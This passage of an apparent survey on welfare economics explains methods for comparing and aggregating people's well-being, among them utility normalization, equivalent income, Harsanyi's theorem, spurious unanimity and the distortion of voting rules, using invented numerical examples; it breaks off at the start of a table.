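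If a theorist adds that an informed person never prefers the worse of two lives, then neither life can be better when informed people disagree about them. In a whole country, somebody will disagree about almost any pair. One informed person who thinks education makes life worse would be enough to make it false that more education improves a life, other things being equal.

A theorist could go further and require informed preferences to match the facts about well-being exactly, which would guarantee agreement. However, preferences were supposed to determine those facts, so the theory becomes circular if it uses the facts to define which preferences count as informed.

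Matthew Adler treats extended "preferences" as judgements about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman point out that this gives up the attempt to base comparisons on preferences alone. A planner may accept this, but will have to defend the judgements on other grounds.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

Another approach is to rescale everybody's utilities by the same rule. *Range normalization* assigns 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. *Variance normalization* gives each person's utilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend variance normalization as a way of giving everyone an equal say.

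The two rules can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose Emily and Faruk face four policies, with these invented utilities:

| Policy | Emily | Faruk | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | −1.00 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.07 |

Both people's utilities have a range of 10, so range normalization divides them all by 10 and A wins. Emily's standard deviation is 5, but Faruk's is only 3.74, because two of the policies are close to Faruk's average. Variance normalization divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so it gives Faruk's differences more weight than Emily's. Moving from A to B raises Faruk's normalized utility by 8/3.74 = 2.14 and lowers Emily's by 10/5 = 2, so B wins.

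The result also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose the planner adds policy E, which scores −10 for Emily and 0 for Faruk. Neither of them would choose E, but adding it doubles Emily's range, so B now beats A by 1.5 to 1.2 under range normalization. The planner could instead normalize over all possible lives, but would then have to decide which lives count as possible.

Giving people an equal say is also different from measuring how much they stand to gain or lose. If Donald can only give the $5 or keep it, both rules treat his loss as equal to the child's gain. That might be reasonable for counting votes, but it is a poor measure of well-being.

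### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors compare people without using utilities. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, explain the method. If a person has income y, and b stands for her health and other circumstances, her *equivalent income* y* is the income that makes her indifferent between

(y, b) and (y*, r)

where r is a reference level of those circumstances, such as perfect health.

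Suppose Emily and Faruk each have a bad back and an income of €2,000 a month. Emily would give up €800 a month to be healthy, and Faruk would give up €200. Their equivalent incomes are therefore €1,200 and €1,800, so Emily is worse off. The method is based on their preferences, not on how happy they say they are.

A simpler rule would be that anyone with a higher income and better health is better off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Redistribution*, explain why this rule conflicts with respect for people's preferences. Here is their argument with invented numbers, for an Emily who cares mainly about health (scored from 0 to 100) and a Faruk who cares mainly about money:

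1. Emily with €3,000 and health of 50 has more of both than Faruk with €2,900 and 40, so Emily is better off.
2. Faruk prefers €2,900 and 40 to €1,100 and 95, and so is better off with the former.
3. Faruk with €1,100 and 95 has more of both than Emily with €1,000 and 90, so Faruk is better off.
4. Emily prefers €1,000 and 90 to €3,000 and 50, and so is better off with the former.

Together, the four steps imply that Emily with €3,000 and health of 50 is better off than herself. Equivalent income avoids this contradiction by applying the simple rule only to people at the reference level. If Emily and Faruk are both perfectly healthy, whoever has more money is better off, whatever their preferences.

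The choice of reference can change who is worse off. Suppose Emily's income rises to €2,100 and she would still give up €800 to be healthy. With perfect health as the reference, her equivalent income is €1,300 and she is still worse off than Faruk. With a bad back as the reference, her equivalent income is €2,100 and his is €2,000, so she is better off. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert defend perfect health as the reference. They argue that if two people are equally ill, the one who cares more about health can plausibly claim to be worse off, but not if both are perfectly healthy.

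Adler and Decancq describe another objection, which Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised against a closely related measure. A planner who combines that measure with an ordinary concern for equality may reject some transfers of goods from richer people to poorer ones. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet conclude that the planner should give absolute priority to the worst off, which removes the problem. Bosmans and colleagues question whether a planner should approve every such transfer, since some take goods from a person who values them greatly and give them to one who does not.

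### Rough comparisons and unknown ones

Pivato (2010) argues in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that rough comparisons can be obvious even if precise ones are impossible. If Zara and everyone close to her are safe and healthy, while Juan and everyone close to him are dying of hemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off on any view of well-being. Many policy questions, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief, require only rough comparisons.

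People also make such comparisons within their own lives. A woman deciding whether to have therapy has to compare her present self with a future self who will want different things. Pivato infers that people can probably compare at least some other minds too.

A second paper, *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato 2010), develops two models. In the first, only some comparisons are possible. With two people, the planner accepts a range of exchange rates between their utilities and ranks one policy above another only if the first has the higher total utility at every rate in the range. In the original example, moving from policy Y to policy X raised Emily's utility by 0.4 and lowered Faruk's by 0.3, so X has the higher total if a unit of Emily's utility is worth more than 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of a unit of Faruk's. If the planner accepts rates from 0.8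 to 2, X ranks above Y. If the planner accepts rates from 0.5 to 2, the two policies cannot be ranked.

Pivato proves that if a social ranking satisfies versions of the Pareto principle and the independence axiom, and does not depend on people's names, it must agree with this one whenever this one ranks two options.

In the second model, an exact comparison exists but the planner does not know it. A person's true well-being is s × v + t, where the planner knows the utility v but not the scale s or the starting point t. The planner assigns probabilities to the possible values of s and t and, under Pivato's conditions, has to choose the policy with the highest expected total well-being. This model can rank X and Y, but it requires the planner to have the right probabilities.

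Probabilities for the exchange rate are not enough to choose between X and Y. Suppose a unit of Emily's utility is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.25 units of Faruk's. In Faruk's units, Emily's expected gain from X is 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.35, which is more than Faruk's loss of 0.3, so X has the higher expected total. In Emily's units, a unit of Faruk's utility is worth either 2 or 0.8, which averages 1.4. Faruk's expected loss is then 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, which is more than Emily's gain of 0.4, so Y has the higher expected total. The results differ because the first calculation treats Faruk's scale as known and the second treats Emily's as known. The planner therefore also needs a view about how uncertain each person's scale is, which a survey of their preferences would not provide.

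### People who cannot rank their own lives

We calculated Emily's equivalent income by assuming that she knew how much she would pay for a healthy back. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert doubt that someone who has been ill for years, or disabled since birth, can always judge what nearly perfect health would be worth. If Emily can't, her equivalent income is an interval containing every income that, combined with perfect health, she can rank neither above nor below her present life.

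In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, Burone and Decancq (2026) measured such intervals in a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. Each person compared her own life with an imaginary one that had perfect health and perfect social relations but less money. The imaginary income started at half her real one, and each answer halved the remaining range. For example, someone with €2,000 a month who preferred the imaginary life at €1,000 would see €500 next. If she then preferred her own life, she would see €750. The questions stopped when the interval was no wider than €1, when she answered "I don't know", or after ten rounds.

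In all, 26% of people said they didn't know. They spent longer on the question than people who made a choice, and those in worse health were more likely to give this answer. Burone and Decancq take this as evidence that the comparison itself was difficult for them. People who found the questions unclear also said they didn't know more often, so confusion probably explains some of the answers. Most people who kept choosing ended with very narrow intervals, and the median width for the whole sample was €2.

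To rank everyone, an analyst has to turn each interval into one number. Burone and Decancq show that only one kind of formula meets these four conditions:

- People with the same interval are equally well off.
- Raising both ends of an interval never lowers well-being.
- A fall in one end can be offset by a rise in the other, at a rate that is the same for everyone.
- If the interval is a single income, well-being equals that income.

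The formula is

well-being = (1 − a) × lower bound + a × upper bound

where a is a number from 0 to 1. The third condition does most of the work, because a determines the rate of exchange. None of the conditions says what a should be.

Suppose Anneke's interval runs from €900 to €3,000 and Pieter's from €1,200 to €1,400. Anneke's well-being is 900 + 2,100a and Pieter's is 1,200 + 200a. These are equal when 1,900a = 300, so a is about 0.16. Anneke counts as worse off if a is lower than that, and Pieter does if it is higher.

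The choice of a made a large difference in the Dutch data. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same to 100 if one person has everything.)

| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income of the worst-off tenth | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Share of the worst-off tenth who said "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Gini coefficient for the whole sample | 39.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 |

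Only 42% of the people in the worst-off tenth when ranked by their lower bounds were still in it when ranked by their upper bounds, and about 11% moved to the best-off tenth. When a is 0, the average income of the worst-off tenth is not far below the whole sample's average of €1,798. Many of these people are in the worst-off tenth mainly because their intervals are wide.

The survey may exaggerate this effect because it stopped after an "I don't know". Someone with €2,000 who gives that answer to the first offer gets an interval from €0 to €2,000, even though she might have rejected €200 without hesitation. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that their intervals may be wider than the true ones. Asking about higher and lower incomes after an "I don't know" would show how much of the width comes from stopping early.

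### Is it safer to use the lower bound?

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert's *safety principle* favours comparing people by their lower bounds, which means setting a to 0. Suppose that if Anneke's preferences became more complete, she might turn out to be worse off than Pieter, however his preferences were completed. Under the principle, the planner then counts her as worse off already. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert argue that some mistakes are worse than others. A planner who wrongly helps Pieter first may leave Anneke at €900, whereas Pieter would have at least €1,200 if the mistake were to help Anneke first.

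This argument is about comparing two people at a time. Burone and Decancq's results show how the principle can exclude badly off people when a programme has limited places. If a programme used the lower bound to select the worst-off tenth of the Dutch sample, it would admit 205 people. About 118 of them would not qualify by the upper bound, and they would take the places of 118 others whose equivalent incomes are among the lowest even by the upper bound. People who knew about the rule would also have a reason to say "I don't know".

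The argument also assumes that there is a truth about Anneke's position that the planner could get wrong. That makes sense if she would settle on a ranking after more thought. But if her preferences would stay incomplete however long she thought, helping Pieter first does not overlook a hidden fact that she is at €900. The safety principle would then need a different argument. Burone and Decancq suggest that caution may be appropriate even if health and money are fundamentally incommensurable, but they do not take a position on why people's preferences are incomplete.

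Because Anneke's preferences could also turn out to make her better off than Pieter, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert offer a more demanding *super safety* principle. In practice, it ranks one person as better off than another if at least one end of her interval is higher than the other's and neither end is lower. It leaves Anneke and Pieter unranked.

### What an analyst can report without choosing a

Burone and Decancq call the comparison of both ends *dominance*. Its rankings hold for every value of a, as long as the same value applies to both people. A stricter test ranks people only if their intervals do not overlap, so its rankings hold even if a differs between the two people. In the Dutch survey, each test could rank about 88% of all pairs after ten rounds.

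For the other pairs, the analyst can report the value of a at which the order changes. Pieter is worse off than Anneke at every value between 0.25 and 0.5, so a minister who thinks any value in that range is defensible does not have to choose one to rank them.

An analyst who has to identify the worst-off tenth can start with the strongest candidates, the people who are in it by both bounds (about 87 of the 205 in the Dutch data). The analyst should also check values of a between 0 and 1, because someone can be in the bottom tenth at both bounds but not in between.

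Some conclusions about the whole population do not depend on the value of a either. At all five values that Burone and Decancq report, well-being was more unequal than income, with a Gini coefficient of at least 34.6, compared with 29.3 for income alone. This result still depends on using perfect health and perfect social relations as the reference.

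## Aggregating uncertain and incomplete preferences

Even with a common scale for Emily's and Faruk's utilities, the planner still needs a rule for combining them. The best-known argument for adding them up is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that everyone's preferences are complete and known to the planner, and that everyone agrees about the probabilities. All of these assumptions are doubtful for idealized preferences.

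### Harsanyi's theorem

A *lottery* here is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences over lotteries obey expected utility theory, that the planner's preferences do too, and that the planner respects the Pareto principle (including by being indifferent whenever everybody else is). Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the conclusion. The planner must rank every lottery p by

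W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, each weight aᵢ is positive, and the constant b makes no difference to the ranking.

An example shows why. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 1 for Emily and 0 for Faruk, a second has 0 for Emily and 1 for Faruk, and a third has 0 for both. The planner's own utilities for these outcomes are 3, 2 and 0. Now consider a policy with a utility of 0.5 for Emily and 0.4 for Faruk. A lottery with a 50% chance of the first outcome, a 40% chance of the second and a 10% chance of the third gives them the same expected utilities. Emily and Faruk are both indifferent between the policy and the lottery, so the planner must be indifferent too. Since the planner obeys expected utility theory, the lottery is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.3 to the planner, and so is the policy. The same reasoning gives any other policy a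 value of three times Emily's utility plus twice Faruk's. (Policies that no such lottery can match need a slightly longer argument.)

The planner chose the weights of 3 for Emily and 2 for Faruk, and the theorem requires only that they be positive. In the earlier example, Emily's utilities were 0.9 for policy X and 0.5 for policy Y, and Faruk's were 0.2 and 0.5. With these weights, X scores 3.1 and Y scores 2.5. If the planner swaps the weights, X scores 2.4 and Y still scores 2.5, so Y wins. Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that different observers would use different weights. He later proposed scaling people's utilities so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorem doesn't justify this. The planner would still have to use judgement to choose the scales instead of the weights.

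Amartya Sen also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all. If someone prefers $500 for certain to a 50% chance of $1,000, her utility rises more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. This may show only that she dislikes risk, not that the first $500 would do her more good than the second. Mongin and Pivato reply that the objection shows only that these utilities *might* not measure well-being. Further assumptions might establish that they do.

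One can also question the assumption that the planner obeys expected utility theory. Suppose two patients need the same indivisible treatment equally badly. If the planner weights them equally, giving the treatment to the first patient scores the same as tossing a coin for it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin gives the second patient a fair chance. Sen, who also criticized Harsanyi, warned against concluding from such a case that the planner should always depart from the theory.

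### When nobody knows who would benefit most

In the 1940s, the economist Abba Lerner asked how to divide a fixed sum of money when nobody knows who would benefit most from it. Suppose a planner has 100 units to divide between two people. One gets utility 2√x from x units and the other gets √x, but the planner does not know which is which.

| Division | Total if the first person has 2√x | Total if the second person has 2√x | Average |
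|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 80 to the first, 20 to the second | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.1 |

A planner who knew that the first person had 2√x would choose the 80–20 division, which gives the highest total. But if each possibility is equally likely, both people have an expected utility of 1.5√x, so the next unit always adds more expected utility for whoever has less. Equal division therefore gives the highest expected total.

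*Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart, 2021) presents Sen's more general version of this result. The planner can use any increasing function of people's utilities, not just their sum, as long as it treats people alike and does not favour inequality. Each extra unit of money must also raise a person's utility by less than the one before.

Critics have mainly objected to the equal probabilities. The economist Ian Little wrote that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". Sen's second version avoids probabilities by using the maximin rule. It assumes only that any person might have any of the utility functions, and that none of them falls without limit. Equal division then guarantees a total of 21.2. An unequal division gives a lower total if the larger share goes to the person who gets less out of money, so equal division has the best worst case.

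Stewart considers a version between these two, in which the planner treats every probability as possible. Equal division is then permissible under five of the six decision rules Stewart considers, but several of these rules also permit extreme inequality. Suppose a planner has $100 to divide between two people, one with utility x and the other with utility √x, and doesn't know which is which. Giving one of them $99.75 and the other 25 cents yields a total of either 100.25 or 10.24, while equal division always yields 57.07. A rule that permits any option that is best under some probability permits the unequal division, because it yields the highest total if the larger share goes to the person with utility x. Complete ignorance therefore strongly supports equality only if the planner is also cautious.

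Planners usually have a little evidence about who benefits more. In the first example, if the planner is 60% confident that the first person has 2√x, the best division is about 57 to 43. Its expected total is 21.26, compared with 21.21 for an equal division, so a planner with weak evidence loses very little by dividing equally.

A planner cannot use the argument to decide how much total income to give up for equality. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) notes that when there are as many possible utility functions as people, Lerner's approach can only compare distributions with the same average income. If a tax that equalizes incomes also reduces total income, the planner needs to know more about the utility functions than that they are concave.

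### People who cannot rank the options

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone can rank every pair of lotteries. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops this assumption by representing each person with a set of utility functions instead of one. A person judges lottery x at least as good as lottery y only if x has at least as much expected utility under every function in the set. If two functions rank x and y in opposite orders, she leaves the pair unranked.

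Suppose a town must decide what to build on an empty site. Ines has one utility function, but Omar has two because he cannot decide whether quiet or exercise matters more to him:

| | Ines | Omar, if quiet matters more | Omar, if exercise matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Pool | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Car park | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Under the Pareto principle (and a technical condition), Danan and colleagues show that society also has a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each person's set. With equal weights, the park totals 15 and the pool 7 using Omar's first function, and the park totals 11 and the pool 10 using his second. Society can therefore rank the park above the pool even though Omar can't, because Ines's preference is strong enough that the park comes out ahead with either of his functions.

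If Ines has only half of Omar's weight, the park wins by 10.5 to 5.5 on his first function, but the pool wins by 8.5 to 6.5 on his second. Society then cannot rank the two, although it still prefers both to the car park. The park wins on both functions only if Ines has more than five-sixths of Omar's weight. A planner who is unsure of the weights can include several weightings in society's set, which may leave more options unranked. Society's preferences can then be incomplete even if every individual's are complete.

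Danan and colleagues' theorem also covers people who have complete preferences that the data only partly identify. If Omar is one of them, the planner can look for more evidence, or assign each function a probability and take the weighted average. Neither would make sense if Omar himself can't decide between quiet and exercise.

### Respecting reserved judgement

The Pareto principle limits the planner's utility functions, but it doesn't require the planner to use all of Omar's. A planner who kept only Omar's second function, and gave Ines half as much weight as Omar, would rank the pool above the park, even though Ines prefers the park and Omar says he can't rank them.

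Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further principle to exclude such rankings: if nobody judges one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. Neither Ines nor Omar judges the pool at least as good as the park, so the planner shouldn't either. The ordinary Pareto principle does not apply here, because Omar does not judge the park at least as good as the pool.

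Their theorem assumes that for at least one pair of outcomes, such as the park and the car park, all the individuals' utility functions give the same ranking. The new principle then holds if and only if society's set contains some weighted sum of each combination of individual utility functions. The planner must therefore include a weighted sum that uses Omar's first function. Any such sum favours the park, because Ines and that function both do. Society must also keep any utility function that belongs to everyone's set. The ordinary Pareto principle allows the planner to discard such functions, even though everyone considers them plausible.

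The new principle has the drawback of being less decisive. If nobody can rank two options, the planner must leave them unranked too, and will need some other basis for choosing between them. This drawback is acceptable if people would still hesitate after getting good information and having time to think. It is less acceptable if Omar hesitates only because nobody has told him how noisy the pool will be. Someone who wants to satisfy idealized preferences should tell him before treating his hesitation as part of what he wants.

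### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has agreed about the probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. Its effects depend on international events, which will lead to either state A or state B. Keeping the status quo gives Ann and Bob each a utility of 0.

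| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility from the reform | 30 | −70 |
| Bob's utility from the reform | −70 | 30 |
| Total | −40 | −40 |

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of state A, while Bob thinks there is an 80% chance of state B. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform. Both want it, so the Pareto principle requires the planner to adopt it. But whichever state occurs, one of them will gain 30 and the other will lose 70, for a total of −40.

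Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. Ann and Bob disagree about which state is likely and about which state would be good, and the two disagreements cancel out. If they learned which state would occur, one of them would oppose the reform.

Spurious unanimity is closely related to an impossibility result that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 and Philippe Mongin proved in a different framework in 1995. If people differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes, a planner who obeys both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle generally has to ignore somebody.

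A pair of small bets shows why. Suppose a bet affects only Ann, who gains 1 in state A and loses 4 in state B. With her beliefs, she expects exactly zero, so she is indifferent to it. Bob is indifferent because it doesn't affect him. The planner must therefore be indifferent as well. If the planner thinks state A has probability q, the bet is worth

(Ann's weight) × (q − 4(1 − q))

to the planner. This is zero only if q is 0.8 or Ann's weight is zero. A similar bet that affects only Bob, with the states reversed, shows that q must be 0.2 or Bob's weight must be zero. Since q can't be both 0.8 and 0.2, the planner has to give at least one of them no weight.

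The problem disappears if people have the same beliefs, because Harsanyi's theorem then applies. It also disappears if they have the same tastes. As Mongin and Pivato explain, the planner can then adopt a weighted average of their probabilities.

One way to avoid the impossibility is to apply the Pareto principle only where people have the same tastes about the outcomes at stake. Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed the more permissive test of whether people would still agree if they exchanged beliefs. With Bob's beliefs, Ann would expect 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 70 = −50 from the reform, so their agreement fails the test. If each of them lost only 5 instead of 70 in the bad state, Ann would expect 2 even with Bob's beliefs, and Bob would expect 2 with hers. The planner could then respect their agreement without deciding who was right about the probabilities. The test is also practical because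 a planner can ask people whether they would still support a policy if their predictions were wrong.

### Would informed people agree?

Harsanyi's true preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Idealizing preferences this far removes spurious unanimity. If Ann and Bob knew whether state A or state B was coming, they would not disagree about probabilities. One would favour the reform and the other would oppose it, and the planner could weigh 30 against −70.

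It does not tell the planner which state is coming, so the planner has to guess what Ann and Bob would believe if informed and use that guess in place of their actual beliefs. The guess makes no difference to the total here, because both states give −40. The guess would matter if state A gave Ann 90. The total would then be 20 in state A and −40 in state B, so the reform would be worthwhile only if state A had a probability of more than two-thirds. The decision would depend on the planner's own forecast, though the planner might defend it by referring to what informed people would want.

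Disagreement can also return among the planners. Suppose two officials with equal votes advise on the original reform. One thinks that informed people would give state A an 80% chance, and gives Ann six times as much weight as Bob, so the reform's expected value for this official is 6 × 10 − 50 = 10. The other makes the opposite judgements and also gets 10. Both recommend the reform, but their unanimity is as spurious as Ann's and Bob's was. A committee should therefore discuss its forecasts and its weights separately, and not just vote on the policy.

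Less demanding ideal conditions do not guarantee agreement either. If the conditions require only that people know the available evidence, two careful people may still interpret it differently and reach different probabilities. A planner could also require that informed people all share one probability, but would have to defend that requirement and then work out what the probability is.

### Ranges of probabilities

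People often have no precise probability in mind, and the economists Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos, Brian Hill and Jean-Marc Tallon found in 2016 that this vagueness can make agreement easier. In their model, each person has a set of plausible probabilities and judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability in the set. If at least one probability belongs to everybody's set, the planner can respect the Pareto principle without ignoring anyone. For example, if Ann's range for state A is 50% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 60%, the planner can use any probability from 50% to 60%.

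Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this escape is fragile. In his more general model, people can find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each probability p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible probabilities and higher for less plausible ones. A person judges option f at least as good as option g if, for every p,

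(expected utility of f at p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g at p)

An implausible probability can therefore block the judgement only if it favours g by a large margin.

Nakamura proves that if some outcomes matter to only one person, the planner must ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers *most* plausible. If Ann thinks 60% is the single most plausible probability for state A and Bob thinks 61% is, the planner must give one of them no weight, even if both consider all the nearby probabilities almost as plausible.

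Exact agreement of this kind must be rare. But a planner who departs slightly from the Pareto principle may do little harm when beliefs are close. In a simpler case, Ann is certain that the probability of state A is 60%, Bob is certain that it is 61%, and the planner uses 60.5%. If a bet gains Ann 1 in state A and loses her 1.52 in state B, she expects to lose 0.008, while the planner expects her to gain about 0.005. The planner would overrule her, but only on a bet that she considers nearly neutral. Nakamura's theorem shows that perfect respect for unanimity is impossible, but a planner who can accept small violations does not have to ignore anyone.

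Respecting reserved judgement causes more trouble with Ann and Bob than it did with Ines and Omar. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) suppose that Ann and Bob both consider every probability from 20% to 80% plausible for state A. Neither judges the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the reform would be better for Ann if state A had a probability of 80% and better for Bob if it had a probability of 20%. Under the new principle, society must not judge the status quo at least as good either. But a planner who weights them equally gets a total of −40 for the reform at every probability, so the status quo is better.

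This is spurious unanimity between people with identical beliefs. They agree only because each relies on a different part of the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the principle generally forces the planner to adopt only one person's tastes. The planner can give weight to several people's tastes only if they all hold the same single probability.

Kurata and Nakamura recover a useful result by limiting their principle to options over which people share the same tastes. Suppose the reform now gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worthwhile only if A's probability is at least 70%. Ann's probability for A ranges from 60% to 80%, and Bob's from 20% to 30%. Ann cannot say whether the reform is better than the status quo, and Bob thinks it is worse. The restricted version of the ordinary Pareto principle would still let the planner adopt a probability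 of 80% and approve the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's restricted principle rules this out because, for every combination of individual probabilities, such as Ann's 60% and Bob's 30%, the planner's set of probabilities must contain some weighted average of them. Any weighted average of 60% and 30% is below 70%, so the planner cannot judge the reform at least as good as the status quo.

This seems a sensible rule for using experts who share a goal. A ministry that consults two panels about a dam's safety should not approve the dam on the most optimistic figure when neither panel would approve it. The ministry still has to decide what to do when its own range of probabilities leaves the options unranked.

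### When everyone prefers the riskier policy

Even if people share the same beliefs, adding up their well-being can conflict with their unanimous choices. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers two people with a moderate illness, whose well-being is 0 if they stay ill and 10 if they recover fully. One medicine will completely cure one of them and do nothing for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one cured. Another will give both a partial recovery, with a well-being of 5.

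| | Event E | Not E |
|---|---|---|
| First medicine | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Second medicine | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Both people know the odds, reason well and care only about their own well-being. They will choose the first medicine if they both like taking risks with their well-being, and the second if they both dislike such risks.

On a *welfarist* view, only people's well-being matters to how good an outcome is, so a welfarist must rank 10 and 0 against 5 and 5 in the same way whatever people's attitudes to risk. If the equal outcome is at least as good, the first medicine can't be the better policy even when both patients prefer it, because neither of its possible outcomes is better. If the unequal outcome is better, the second medicine can't be the better policy even when both patients prefer it. This argument assumes that it doesn't matter which patient gets the 10, and that a policy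 can be better only if its outcome is better in at least one state.

Idealizing the patients' preferences would not help, because Cibinel already assumes they are informed and rational. But the objection also assumes that well-being has a scale independent of attitudes to risk, and that more than one such attitude is reasonable. Harsanyi's approach avoids the conflict by using utilities that include those attitudes. For example, if both patients' utility is the square root of their well-being, they prefer the second medicine, which gives a total of 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the first. If their utility is the square of their well-being, they prefer the first medicine, which gives a total of 100, compared with 50 for the second.

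Cibinel thinks this is a poor way to measure well-being. If we cared only about someone's well-being, we would want them to be in less pain, whether or not they liked risk. One could instead measure well-being separately and let attitudes to risk affect how much each person's well-being counts, but this has odd results even when no risk is involved. Suppose 10 units of well-being count as 10 for a risk-neutral person and 8 for a risk-averse one, while 2 units count as 2 for the risk-neutral person and 3 for the risk-averse one. The planner should then give a 10-unit benefit to the risk-neutral person but a 2-unit benefit to the risk-averse one.

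Cibinel also considers ranking policies only by unanimous preference, and ranking each outcome by the policy that produced it. This respects people's choices but can rank a disaster above a good result because everybody wanted the gamble that led to the disaster. A second theorem shows that, on fairly weak assumptions, any theory that always respects such unanimous choices must either let attitudes to risk decide who should get a certain benefit, or rank one outcome above another when everyone is equally well off in both.

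A planner who compares people by their equivalent incomes faces this conflict, because those incomes come from choices that involve no risk. Suppose two people each have an equivalent income of €1,000. One scheme would raise one of them, chosen by a coin toss, to €3,000 and leave the other at €1,000. A second scheme would raise both to €2,100. Both people prefer the first scheme, but a planner who adds equivalent incomes will choose the second, because it totals €4,200 instead of €4,000.

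## Choosing for a group from rankings or partial data

A planner who wants to add up people's well-being needs to know how strongly they prefer one option to another, but most votes record only which option they prefer. Suppose 100 people vote on policies A and B. Of these, 51 value both policies at about 0.5 and lean slightly towards A, while the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. Majority rule picks A, which gives a total well-being of about 51 × 0.5 = 25.5. B would have given about 25.5 + 49 = 74.5, or 2.9 times as much.

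The *distortion* of a voting rule is the largest ratio of this kind that could occur:

distortion = the largest possible value of (total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the option the rule picks)

The maximum covers every set of rankings people might submit and all the utilities that fit them, but one can also calculate it for a single set of rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea in 2006, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed.

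Picking B would have been at least as risky, because the planner sees only the votes, and the 51 might have been the ones with strong feelings. B would then total 24.5 and A 75.5, a ratio of 3.1. Tossing a coin gives a better guarantee. Each person's two values add up to 1, so the totals for A and B add up to 100, and the coin gives 50 on average. The better policy can total at most 75.5, so the ratio is at most about 1.5. This guarantee holds only on average, and the coin will still pick the worse policy half the time.

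Making each person's utilities add up to 1 is a substantial assumption. Because the scale of each person's utilities is arbitrary, rankings provide very little information about total welfare without some such limit. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that no rule could then improve much on picking an option at random. Like equalizing ranges or variances, equalizing totals ignores who has more at stake.

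### How large the loss can be

The possible loss grows with the number of options. Suppose n people rank m options, and the planner picks the option ranked first by the most people. At least n/m people rank it first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten options.

Anshelevich and colleagues use a set of rankings to show why other rules cannot do much better. In a version with 80 people and ten options, eight options each get ten first places, and the other two each get 40 second places. If the planner picks one of the eight, its ten supporters may value all the options equally, at 0.1 each, and everyone else may value it at nothing, so its total is 1. The second-placed option that those ten did not rank second might be worth 0.5 to each of the 40 people who did and 0.1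 to each of the ten, for a total of 21.

Picking a second-placed option could be even worse, because an option that nobody ranks first is worth nothing if everybody cares only about their first choice. The *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it, can pick such an option, so its distortion is unlimited. Many people would still consider everyone's second choice a sensible compromise. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) objects that distortion measures only a rule's worst result, however rare.

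A planner can get a more relevant figure by calculating the worst case for the rankings actually collected. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian et al., 2026) gives a fast method for finding the lottery over options with the best guarantee. The method relies on a proof that in some worst case, each person values her top few options equally and the rest at zero, as in the example with 100 people. The paper also calculates exact guarantees for a family of lottery rules when there are up to five options. These are much better than the guarantees from the general formulas, and different rules come out best.

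Another approach treats people and options as points in space, and measures how bad an option is for a person by the distance between them. Suppose two possible sites for a library are 4 km apart. Fifty people prefer site A but live halfway between the two, and fifty live next to site B. The average distance is 3 km to A and 1 km to B. A planner who sees only the votes sees a tie, and could pick A, which makes the average distance three times as long as it needs to be. Picking B carries the same risk, because the positions could be reversed. A coin toss gives an expected average of 2 km in both cases.

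The table shows the best guarantees that rules based only on rankings can achieve with m options:

| Assumption | Rule that names one winner | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
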